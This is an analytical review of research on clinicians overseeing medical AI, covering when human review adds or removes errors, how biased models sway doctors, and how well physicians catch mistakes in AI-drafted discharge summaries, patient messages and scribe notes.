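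The left side measures how well she discriminates, that is, how many times more likely she is to override a wrong answer than a correct one. This ratio has to exceed 9 when the AI's error rate is 10 per cent, and 49 when it is 2 per cent. Equivalently, more than half of the answers she overrides must be wrong. As the AI improves, wrong answers become rarer, so a doctor who disagrees with it is increasingly likely to be mistaken.

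This also helps explain why cognitive forcing can look good in one study and poor in another. Suppose that committing first makes reviewers override both correct and incorrect outputs more often, as Fogliato and colleagues found, so that *d* rises from 50 to 70 per cent and *f* from 3 to 5 per cent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the net benefit of review per 1,000 cases rises slightly, from 23 errors avoided to 25. At 2 per cent, the net harm rises from about 19 added errors to 35. On this reasoning, hospitals should use cognitive forcing with mediocre systems and be wary of it with very good ones. The heart-sound result doesn't fit this argument well, because cognitive forcing failed there with the worst system possible.

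Fear of being sued, however, discourages doctors from overriding AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that physicians who go against an AI's recommendation are more likely to lose a malpractice case. A doctor who overrides the AI less often for this reason will reject fewer of its correct answers but also accept more of its errors.

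To weigh mistakes by their seriousness, suppose an uncorrected AI error does *k* times as much harm as a correct answer wrongly overturned. The condition becomes *k* × *e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*. If the model has a 2 per cent error rate and the reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its correct answers, review does more good than harm when *k* is above 4.9. A value that high is quite possible when the AI's errors are missed heart attacks and the reviewer's are extra blood tests, but less likely when both concern the choice between two antibiotics.

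But *d* and *f* can vary for the same person. Once a model stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be subtle and harder to catch, so *d* may fall as *e* does. It is also generous to assume that the physician corrects every error she catches, because she can correctly reject the AI's diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

Few hospitals know any of these numbers for their own staff. To estimate *d*, Neely suggests planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. To estimate *f*, the hospital would also have to include cases known to be correct and count how many the reviewers overturn. Without these correct cases, the test would favour a reviewer who rejects everything.

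### Should clinicians step aside?

Some physicians conclude from scores like those of Goh and Everett that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, or than physicians who control an AI. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued this for five cognitive tasks in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the tasks as gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests with cost in mind, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030 and call their conclusion "unsettling" but probable.

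The arithmetic supports this view. If models continue to improve and reviewers do not, routine review will add more errors than it removes on some tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the same concern from critics, who claim that a human reviewer may add noise.

But clinicians should not necessarily step aside wherever the AI alone scores higher than they do. The condition does not include the reviewer's own unaided error rate. A physician who would misdiagnose a quarter of the cases herself can still improve on an AI that misses a tenth, if she overrides it only on strong grounds. The relevant comparison is between the AI alone and the AI with a reviewer. In Everett's trial, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In Goh's study, physicians with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone, but they were using the model as a reference source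 and had no instruction to check its answers.

Defenders of the clinician's role also object to testing models on vignettes. By the time a vignette reaches the model, someone has examined the patient, decided which findings matter and written them down. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases left out history-taking, physical examination and test selection, and that models may have an advantage on vignettes because they were trained on similar texts. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex reasoning, but says the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

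Missing or wrong data raise *e*. A model that is wrong about 2 per cent of tidy vignettes may be wrong about 10 per cent of real patients, whose records omit a drug or contain another patient's blood result. In the example above, that increase is enough for a reviewer who made results worse to make them better. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 2,400 real hospital cases in which models had to gather and interpret the information as well as name the disease. A good diagnostic score did not guarantee good performance on the other tasks. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* reports that researchers who tested a model on clinical reasoning warned that it may name the right diagnosis and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

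The objection is losing some force because newer tests require the AI to gather information itself. Medical Economics mentions, as part of Emanuel's evidence, an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" that improved accuracy at lower cost. This is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which starts with little information and has to ask questions and order tests. It was still tested on simulated cases, in which every question gets an answer, even one that a real patient might be too confused to give.

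AI can help when physicians question patients themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed simulated patients, and an AI advised them during some of the consultations. Their top three diagnoses included a correct one in 75 per cent of consultations with the AI and 65 per cent without.

Patients' wishes are a different kind of omission, one that better data won't fix. Suppose the AI recommends surgery for an 85-year-old man, and a scoring panel agrees. His doctor knows that he would rather stay out of hospital for his remaining months, so she recommends pain relief. Her decision is counted as overturning a correct answer. Some of the cases counted in a study's *f* may therefore be good care, which makes review appear less useful than it is.

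But neither omission shows that the clinician should check the AI's reasoning. She could examine the patient, enter the findings, ask what the patient wants and leave the diagnosis to the software. The missing data are a reason for her to intervene earlier, when the record is incomplete and she can still add to it. She may be much better at supplying missing information than at spotting the one wrong diagnosis in fifty.

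Rajpurkar proposes dividing the cases instead. The AI would read those for which its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. Suppose that the 2 per cent model makes 5 of its 20 errors in 900 high-confidence cases and 15 in the other 100. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the correct answers would add about 39 errors overall if she reviewed all 1,000 cases. If she reviewed only the 100 low-confidence cases, she would correct seven or eight errors and spoil about four answers, a net reduction of about three errors.

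The proposal depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If a system failed as the heart-sound AI did, while remaining confident, its worst mistakes would bypass the clinicians. To catch this, a hospital would have to keep checking a random sample of the confident cases against the right answers.

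## Biased advice: do clinicians correct it or absorb it

Checking a random sample of an AI's answers shows how often it is wrong, but the average can hide errors that fall mostly on one kind of patient. A model that misses 5 per cent of pneumonias might miss them at random, or nearly all in patients under 40. The second pattern is a bias, which *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) defines as a systematic error in an algorithm's outputs or processes. The cause is often training data that include too few patients of some kind, or that record doctors' past mistakes about them.

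Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, point out that bias in algorithms has received much more attention than bias in the people who use them. A doctor may take women's chest pain less seriously than men's, or trust computers too much. Bias in either the doctor or the model can affect a decision even when the other is fair, because doctors can follow biased advice or ignore fair advice. Hospitals that rely on clinicians as a safeguard hope that a fair-minded doctor will notice and correct a model's bias.

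### A skewed model and its heatmaps

In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden and serious breathing problem. They asked the clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was contributing. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with an AI's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

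Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately skewed. One skewed model, described in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanatory heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray marking the areas the prediction was based on. The skewed models' heatmaps marked plainly irrelevant areas, such as low-density bones, which are a sign of age rather than pneumonia. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results.

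| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Skewed model | 61.7% |
| Skewed model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The skewed models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. The heatmaps recovered two of those points, which could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. Michigan Engineering shows one X-ray on which the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

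The researchers had expected such obvious heatmaps to put clinicians on their guard. The heatmaps may have failed partly because two-thirds of the participants did not know that patients' demographics could systematically bias AI, so a patch of colour over a bone may have looked like an oddity rather than a warning. A heatmap also shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how. Clinicians have to work out for themselves that bone density indicates age, that the model is using age as a shortcut, and that its prediction therefore cannot be trusted. Even then, they still have to diagnose a hard case with a misleading number in mind.

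Kostick-Quenet and Gerke raise a different objection, quoting an earlier warning that explanations generated after the fact are "fool's gold" because they need not be the real reasons for a prediction. That was not the problem in Michigan, where the heatmaps clearly showed the flaw. Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and to 88.5 per cent when a heatmap was added, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

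### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't recognise a bad prediction, the software could withhold it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses. For one group, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

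On the diagnoses that the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without AI, 50 per cent when they saw the wrong prediction and 55 per cent when the system hid it. Hiding it ended the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians then failed to give 42 per cent of needed treatments, compared with 31 per cent without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction gave no information about the diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took it as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily.

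This complicates plans to divide cases between AI and clinicians, such as Rajpurkar's, because they tend to assume that a clinician who gets no output works as she would have without the software. The experiment also made the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers knew the right answers and could hide every wrong prediction.

### Instructions and flags

Designers can also change how the advice is worded. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the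 summary described him as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants had no AI. Others received advice from a fair language model or from one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag marking the call for risk of violence. No flag appeared when the model favoured medical help.

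The table gives the clinicians' odds of calling the police for one group of men relative to another. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Black men, relative to white men | Muslim men, relative to men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Fair model, instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased model, instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Fair model, flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
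| Biased model, flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the biased instructions produced statistically significant differences. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that clinicians who would call the police for 30 per cent of white men would call them for about 40 per cent of Black men in the same situation. Non-experts responded similarly, so clinical experience gave little protection.

Reporting a finding and leaving the choice of action to the clinician may limit the effect of biased advice, but it also weakens good advice. Instructions from the fair model raised the odds that a clinician would call the police 2.7-fold, while flags from the same model raised them only 1.6-fold. The protection against bias may also not hold elsewhere. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have ignored its flags because they found this unreasonable, so a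 subtler bias might still have influenced their decisions.

The Michigan experiment is another reason to doubt that flags are safe. Its models only rated how likely each diagnosis was, which is closer to a flag than to an instruction, but clinicians still followed them when they were wrong. Perhaps wording matters less when the software answers the same question the clinician is asking. A flag for violence still leaves the clinician to decide whom to call, but a high score for pneumonia is more or less the diagnosis. A hospital would do better to test flags and instructions on its own staff, and compare their decisions across groups of patients, than to assume that a flag is safe.

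### After the AI is switched off

People may keep making a biased model's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute asked participants to judge whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a fictitious disease. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 pictures correctly. It mislabelled the other ten, all of which had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones.

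In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the ten pictures on which its advice was wrong, compared with 6 per cent for those without it. After the AI was turned off, people who had used it still got 18 per cent of such pictures wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the others. In the next experiment, half of the participants used the AI first, and their error rate barely fell when it was turned off, from 37 to 33 per cent. The other half practised alone first, but this did not protect them, and their error rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent once the AI came on. About four in five participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

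The three experiments tested psychology students in the first and online recruits in the other two, not clinicians, and the participants had learned about the disease a few minutes earlier. A radiologist with ten years' experience has far more knowledge to help her catch a machine's errors, but she might also use the machine for years rather than a quarter of an hour. There is slight evidence that clinicians can absorb a model's tendencies. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions.

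The 2026 paper also tests a simple remedy, a message at the start saying that AI can be biased and wrong. In the largest of its experiments, people who had read the warning misclassified 32 per cent of the misleading pictures while the AI was on, compared with 35 per cent for those without a warning and 4 per cent for people working alone. After the AI was turned off, the figures were 15, 24 and 6 per cent. The warning hardly helped people resist the AI's errors while it was on. It may have helped them recover afterwards, but even the gap between 15 and 24 per cent could be due to chance.

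### Fair advice about two different patients

The experiments discussed so far gave people bad advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, studied mostly sound advice given to physicians who might themselves be biased. They showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, were shown or asked for GPT-4's advice on each, and could then change their answers.

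Physicians' accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent for the white male patient and from 63 to 80 per cent for the Black female patient. Much of the gain came from the first question, where only 12 per cent had initially chosen to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. These physicians were evidently willing to be corrected, unlike many in Goh's 2024 trial.

The difference between the two patients stayed about the same, at 16 points before the advice and 15 after. Physicians did better for the Black woman, which was unexpected because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. The researchers suggest that being watched over a video call may have made the physicians more careful.

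Goh and colleagues conclude that the AI improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. That is true of this case, but the researchers found that GPT-4's suggestions did not vary with the patient's race or sex, so physicians had no biased advice to absorb or reject. The trial suggests that fair advice improves decisions by about the same amount for everyone and leaves an existing gap unchanged. With 25 physicians per patient and a single case, the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap.

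*Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* reports a May 2023 test using vignettes that differed only in the patient's background. In a chest pain vignette, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, white men and white women, but not for Black women. If Goh's physicians had received advice like that, their willingness to revise their answers might have done harm.

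### What one reviewer can see

A physician who received that advice about a Black woman would see a list of possible diagnoses without coronary disease. She might add it herself, but she would not know that the chatbot had suggested it for a white woman with the same symptoms. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a broader argument about this problem in a viewpoint published in The Lancet in June 2026. According to the summary by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, they argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. In their view, clinicians lack the time to question outputs, AI can spread existing inequities on a new scale, and a single reviewer, whom the rules assume to be neutral, will not detect harms that affect particular combinations of groups, such as older women from an ethnic minority.

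One doctor may see too few patients to tell whether a model misses a disease more often in women than in men. Suppose a model misses heart failure in 10 per cent of the men who have it and 20 per cent of the women. A doctor sees 20 men and 20 women with heart failure in a year, and eventually learns of every miss. On average, the model will miss two of the men and four of the women. But there is about a one in four chance that it will miss no more women than men among her patients. If it instead missed 15 per cent of both sexes, there would still be about a one in four chance that it missed at least two more women than men.

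A hospital with 50 such doctors would miss about 100 men and 200 women. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

The doctor can still reduce the harm without detecting the pattern. If she and her colleagues catch half of the misses in each sex, 50 men and 100 women remain, and the gap shrinks from 100 patients to 50. Abulibdeh and colleagues' case is therefore weaker where each error is visible by itself, and much stronger for borderline decisions. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have symptoms that could justify either a referral or a month's wait, and the model refers 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A reviewer could reasonably approve all 200 recommendations, because none is wrong, and the women would still get less care.

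### Finding bias across patients

The earliest chance to prevent this is in choosing the training data, where the problem is also easiest to hide. Jenna Wiens, one of the Michigan researchers, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records may learn that being female lowers the risk. Testing the model separately on men and women may not expose the fault if the test uses the same records. Suppose 200 women had heart failure, doctors recorded it in 150, and the model finds exactly those 150. The test would show that the model caught every case, although it missed a quarter of them. Somebody has to check the diagnoses themselves, for instance by having specialists reread a sample of charts. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes the definition of the label and the tool's performance in subgroups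 among the things to ask about before trusting a tool.

If the labels are reliable, subgroup testing can find bias that a single reviewer can't, by comparing the rates of missed cases and false alarms across groups. Heatmaps and other explanations may be more useful in this testing than at the bedside, because a tester can look at thousands together. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends combining explanations of a model's overall behaviour with measures of fairness. If age or race has an outsized influence on the predictions, that is a reason to investigate.

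Another test changes only one detail of a case. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) swapped or removed the patient's gender in written cases, or made the patient sound less certain, and asked four language models whether the patient needed a clinic visit or further tests. The models changed their recommendations more often than the human readers did. The comparison is limited because the readers were medical students and hospitals now have newer models available. But a hospital could run the same test on any product before buying it, which a doctor can't do while treating a patient because she sees only one version of the case.

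Every method that relies on counting has trouble with small groups. A tester needs about 200 patients with the disease in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap in the heart failure example. If older women from one minority make up 2 per cent of heart failure patients, finding 200 of them means collecting about 10,000 cases, more than most hospitals could gather in a reasonable time. Institutions will therefore also find it hard to detect the harms to combined groups that worry Abulibdeh and colleagues, unless several pool their data.

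Adam and colleagues call for continual audits of models in use, and their experiment shows why these audits should also cover clinicians' final decisions. The same biased model led to unequal decisions when its advice was worded one way, but they detected no such effect with the other wording. An audit of the model's outputs alone would have missed this difference. If Vicente and Matute's findings carry over to clinicians, hospitals should also keep comparing decisions for some time after withdrawing a biased model.

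Somebody must also be able to act on an audit. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose governance by the affected communities, with the authority to suspend a harmful system, and want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a more modest proposal from researchers at Duke and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. They would give reviewers knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene, from the system's purchase to its retirement. Knowledge of the system could include its error rates by group. A doctor who knows that the model misses twice as many cases in women as in men can check every woman it clears more carefully, even though she could not have discovered the difference from her own patients.

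## Checking what the AI wrote: patient messages and discharge summaries

Hospitals now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, notes of consultations, and discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay for the patient and the next doctor. A clinician edits and signs each draft before release. A doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis has one answer to accept or reject, but a clinician reviewing a discharge summary may have to check fifty statements, any of which could be wrong.

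### False statements and omissions

When a patient sends a message through a hospital's website, the software gives an AI model the message and part of the patient's record, then puts the model's draft reply in the doctor's inbox. The doctor can send the draft unchanged, edit it or write a new reply. For a discharge summary, the model writes a draft from the record of the hospital stay. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the note.

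Suppose a patient writes to her doctor that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. If the AI's draft reply mentions a knee operation she never had, the doctor can check the record and delete it. If the draft only advises her to rest the leg, each sentence may be reasonable, but the reply leaves out the possibility of a blood clot. To notice the omission, the doctor has to work out what a good reply would contain and compare the draft with it.

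Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of these, 47 per cent omitted relevant information, 42 per cent contained invented details and 10 per cent contained inaccuracies. Most of the errors had little potential for harm, and newer models probably make fewer. But Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a recent tool, built into the electronic record, that still invented details and ignored most of the patient's record. Ignoring much of a long record may be harmless, since much of it is irrelevant to any one task, but a doctor who reads only the output can't tell whether the tool missed anything important.

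Checking for omissions takes time because the doctor has to read the sources herself. Suppose she needs six minutes to read a patient's record and four to write the summary. If she reads the whole record and then spends two minutes correcting an AI draft, the job takes eight minutes instead of ten. If she finishes in two minutes, she can't have read the whole record. She may not need to if she has looked after the patient all week, but a doctor covering for a colleague does.

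*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes the same problem with AI answers based on medical research. A physician can quickly check that a cited study exists. It takes longer to check that the model interpreted the study correctly. Checking that its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient takes longer still, and by then the physician may have redone most of the work.

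### Doctors replying to patients

In a simulation reported in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors find errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The errors were either factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025).

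Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35 to 45 per cent) sent each erroneous draft without edits, and 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each error. For each draft, at least four physicians therefore made edits but left the error in place. No more than five physicians can have corrected all four errors.

Four in five physicians nonetheless agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 15 of the 20 considered the drafts safe. Since at least 15 missed one or more errors, at least ten both missed an error and considered the drafts safe.

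The study was small, and its physicians were answering patients they had never met. It also can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves. A tired doctor writing without AI might also forget to mention a blood clot.

Less experienced clinicians may do even worse. Ashoo reports a September 2026 study, also in npj Digital Medicine, in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information generated by GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They detected 15.8 per cent of the hallucinations, and 13 per cent of the clinicians found none. They were no better at finding errors when more was at stake for the patient.

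### Discharge summaries for children

A trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted on medRxiv in October 2026, shows more clearly which errors doctors miss. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either prepared from templates, as usual, or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

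Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82 per cent), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27 per cent). Even with such small numbers, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Some false statements, like omissions, are hard to notice. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice if the AI adds a symptom the child never had. She is less likely to notice a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because it appears where she expects to find something. In a child's record, "CP" might mean chest pain or cerebral palsy. If the doctor wrote "CP" herself, she may remember what she meant and skim over the words that replaced it.

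The raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, and families understood the instructions about equally well in both groups. This is reassuring, but 117 cases are too few to rule out rare serious errors. Nearly a quarter of the children were also missing from the analysis, and the results may not hold in other emergency departments, which may use different shorthand.

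Evaluations should also compare the AI's drafts with what doctors write without it. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that rushed physicians routinely write incomplete summaries, and that drafts generated from the electronic record reduced the safety risks after discharge. A draft with a few remaining errors may still be better than a rushed doctor's summary that omits a medication change.

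### What editing costs and what it changes

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) timed eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital who were randomly assigned either to edit AI drafts or to write from templates. Seventeen doctors completed the study, each preparing a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients.

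Doctors working without AI spent about seven and a half minutes on a summary and just under three on a referral. Those with AI drafts finished summaries about 59 seconds faster but took 53 seconds longer on referrals. Either difference could be due to chance. Still, a draft would plausibly help less with the referral. The doctors had just written a summary for the same patient and could write a short letter quickly, but those with a draft had to read it first.

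Ophthalmologists who did not know how each document had been produced preferred the edited drafts to the doctors' own writing on most quality measures. They rated the unedited drafts lowest, so the editing was worth doing in Kyoto. The hospital's ophthalmology department had helped develop the software, and several of the raters were also researchers on the study.

By contrast, a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes found that editing made AI drafts slightly less complete. JUCM reports that six physicians produced notes for 50 cases both by hand and by editing AI drafts. On a five-point scale for completeness, the edited notes scored 4.23, compared with 4.34 for the untouched drafts and 4.03 for the handwritten notes. The physicians may have cut details on purpose to keep the notes short, which might help a reader with little time.

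Doctors answering patients' messages often don't use AI drafts at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4 per cent. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12 to 20 per cent. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that staff never answered, so staff had more text to look through.

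Drafts can also slow doctors down when they do use them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent even though many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing their own replies. When they adapted a drafting system to the task, editing fell by 26 per cent, according to Patient Care Online (2026).

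### AI scribes

An AI scribe's draft should be easier to check, because the doctor took part in the conversation. But a scribe can record only what is said aloud. If a doctor examines a patient's abdomen and doesn't say what she finds, the finding will be missing from the draft unless she adds it. She also checks the draft from memory, which will be less reliable if she signs all her notes at the end of the day.

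*The doctor's blind spot*, an essay on bias and oversight in medical AI, cites an analysis suggesting that about 30 per cent of physician practices had adopted AI scribes. It also mentions a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which about 95 per cent of the AI-generated notes had no significant errors. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get an average of one note a day with a significant error, and would have to check all 20 to be sure of finding it.

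It is much less clear how often doctors do find it. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a major review which found that health systems measured whether clinicians liked their scribes but neglected patient safety. A low rate of editing could mean that the notes are good or that nobody is reading them. Even a high rate is weak evidence that doctors catch the errors, since in the paediatric trial they edited 83 per cent of the drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations uncorrected.

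### A system built for review

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes an attempt to design the whole process around the reviewer. Its version of AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat, may ask about symptoms but must not offer a diagnosis or advice tailored to the patient. A second AI agent screens each reply and rewrites any that contain such advice. When the interview ends, AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

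A physician then reviews all of this in a "clinician cockpit", which the team designed with help from ten outpatient doctors. The screen shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. She can complete the review at any time after the interview, and the patient receives no individual advice until she has approved it.

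The researchers tested the design on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians reviewed the results in the cockpit without knowing who or what had done the interview. Independent physicians then judged the outcome, and an AI grader checked the diagnoses.

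| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message to patient accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

AMIE did best overall, but the last row is most informative about review. Edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Reviewers helped the human groups more often, probably because those groups had left more to correct. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the same reviewer becomes less useful as the work improves. Vedadi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the reviewers and raters had different readers in mind. A rater who wants a full list of possible diagnoses may mark down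 a note that a physician has shortened for the patient.

The reviewers were good at correcting invented details, which were about as common in AMIE's notes as in those written by people. They could check any sentence against the transcript, but the transcript contains no answer to a question AMIE never asked. On average, AMIE covered 64 per cent of the warning signs listed for each case, more than either human group. A good clinician would not ask about all of them, so a gap isn't necessarily a mistake. When it is, the physician needs to speak to the patient, and in interviews the reviewers complained that the cockpit gave them too little opportunity to do that.

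Reviewing a case took about 60 per cent of the time physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. That comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because few doctors are used to consulting by typing. AMIE's notes were longer than those of the human groups and took slightly more time to review, and the physicians found reviewing demanding. Independent raters considered the reviewing physician's decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, though this was a larger share than for either human group.

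The trial can't show how much the cockpit contributed, because reviewers used it for all three groups. AMIE's advantage came from the interviews and notes. To test the cockpit, the researchers would have to give some reviewers the same notes in an ordinary record system.

### AMIE with real patients

AMIE has since been tried in a clinic under a different form of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. This version told patients about possible diagnoses before their own doctor had reviewed those diagnoses, so the study did not test withholding advice until after review.

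A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. None of the supervisors had to, but they spoke up three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live supervision allows mistakes to be corrected within minutes, but it would be hard to justify outside a trial because it takes a doctor's time for the whole conversation, on top of the appointment.

The patients' doctors were supposed to read the transcript or a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at either. The true share may be higher, because doctors who were too busy to read a transcript may also have been too busy to fill in a survey. In this study the patient still saw the doctor, so an unread summary did little harm. If the doctor's signature had been the only safeguard, more than a quarter of these cases would have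 gone through without real review or waited until somebody had time.

### Making errors easier to find

Doctors in these studies were best at catching claims that conflicted with something they already knew or could quickly look up. They were much worse at catching wrong statements that looked plausible. Omissions are probably even harder to catch, although none of the studies measured separately how often reviewers caught them.

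Linking each sentence to its source would help doctors spot unsupported statements. A doctor who doubts that a child vomited could click on the sentence and see the nurse's note, or see that there was no note. The cockpit's transcript serves a similar purpose, but she has to find the passage herself. Links don't reveal omissions, so the software could also list the abnormal results, new drugs and planned tests that appear in the record but not in the draft.

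Abbreviation errors are simpler to fix. The software could show the original shorthand beside each expansion, or expand only the shorthand on a list approved by the department. The doctors who use the shorthand could write that list before the system goes live. This would probably prevent more errors than asking them to read every draft more carefully, since 16 of the 22 wrong expansions got past doctors who were already editing most of the drafts.

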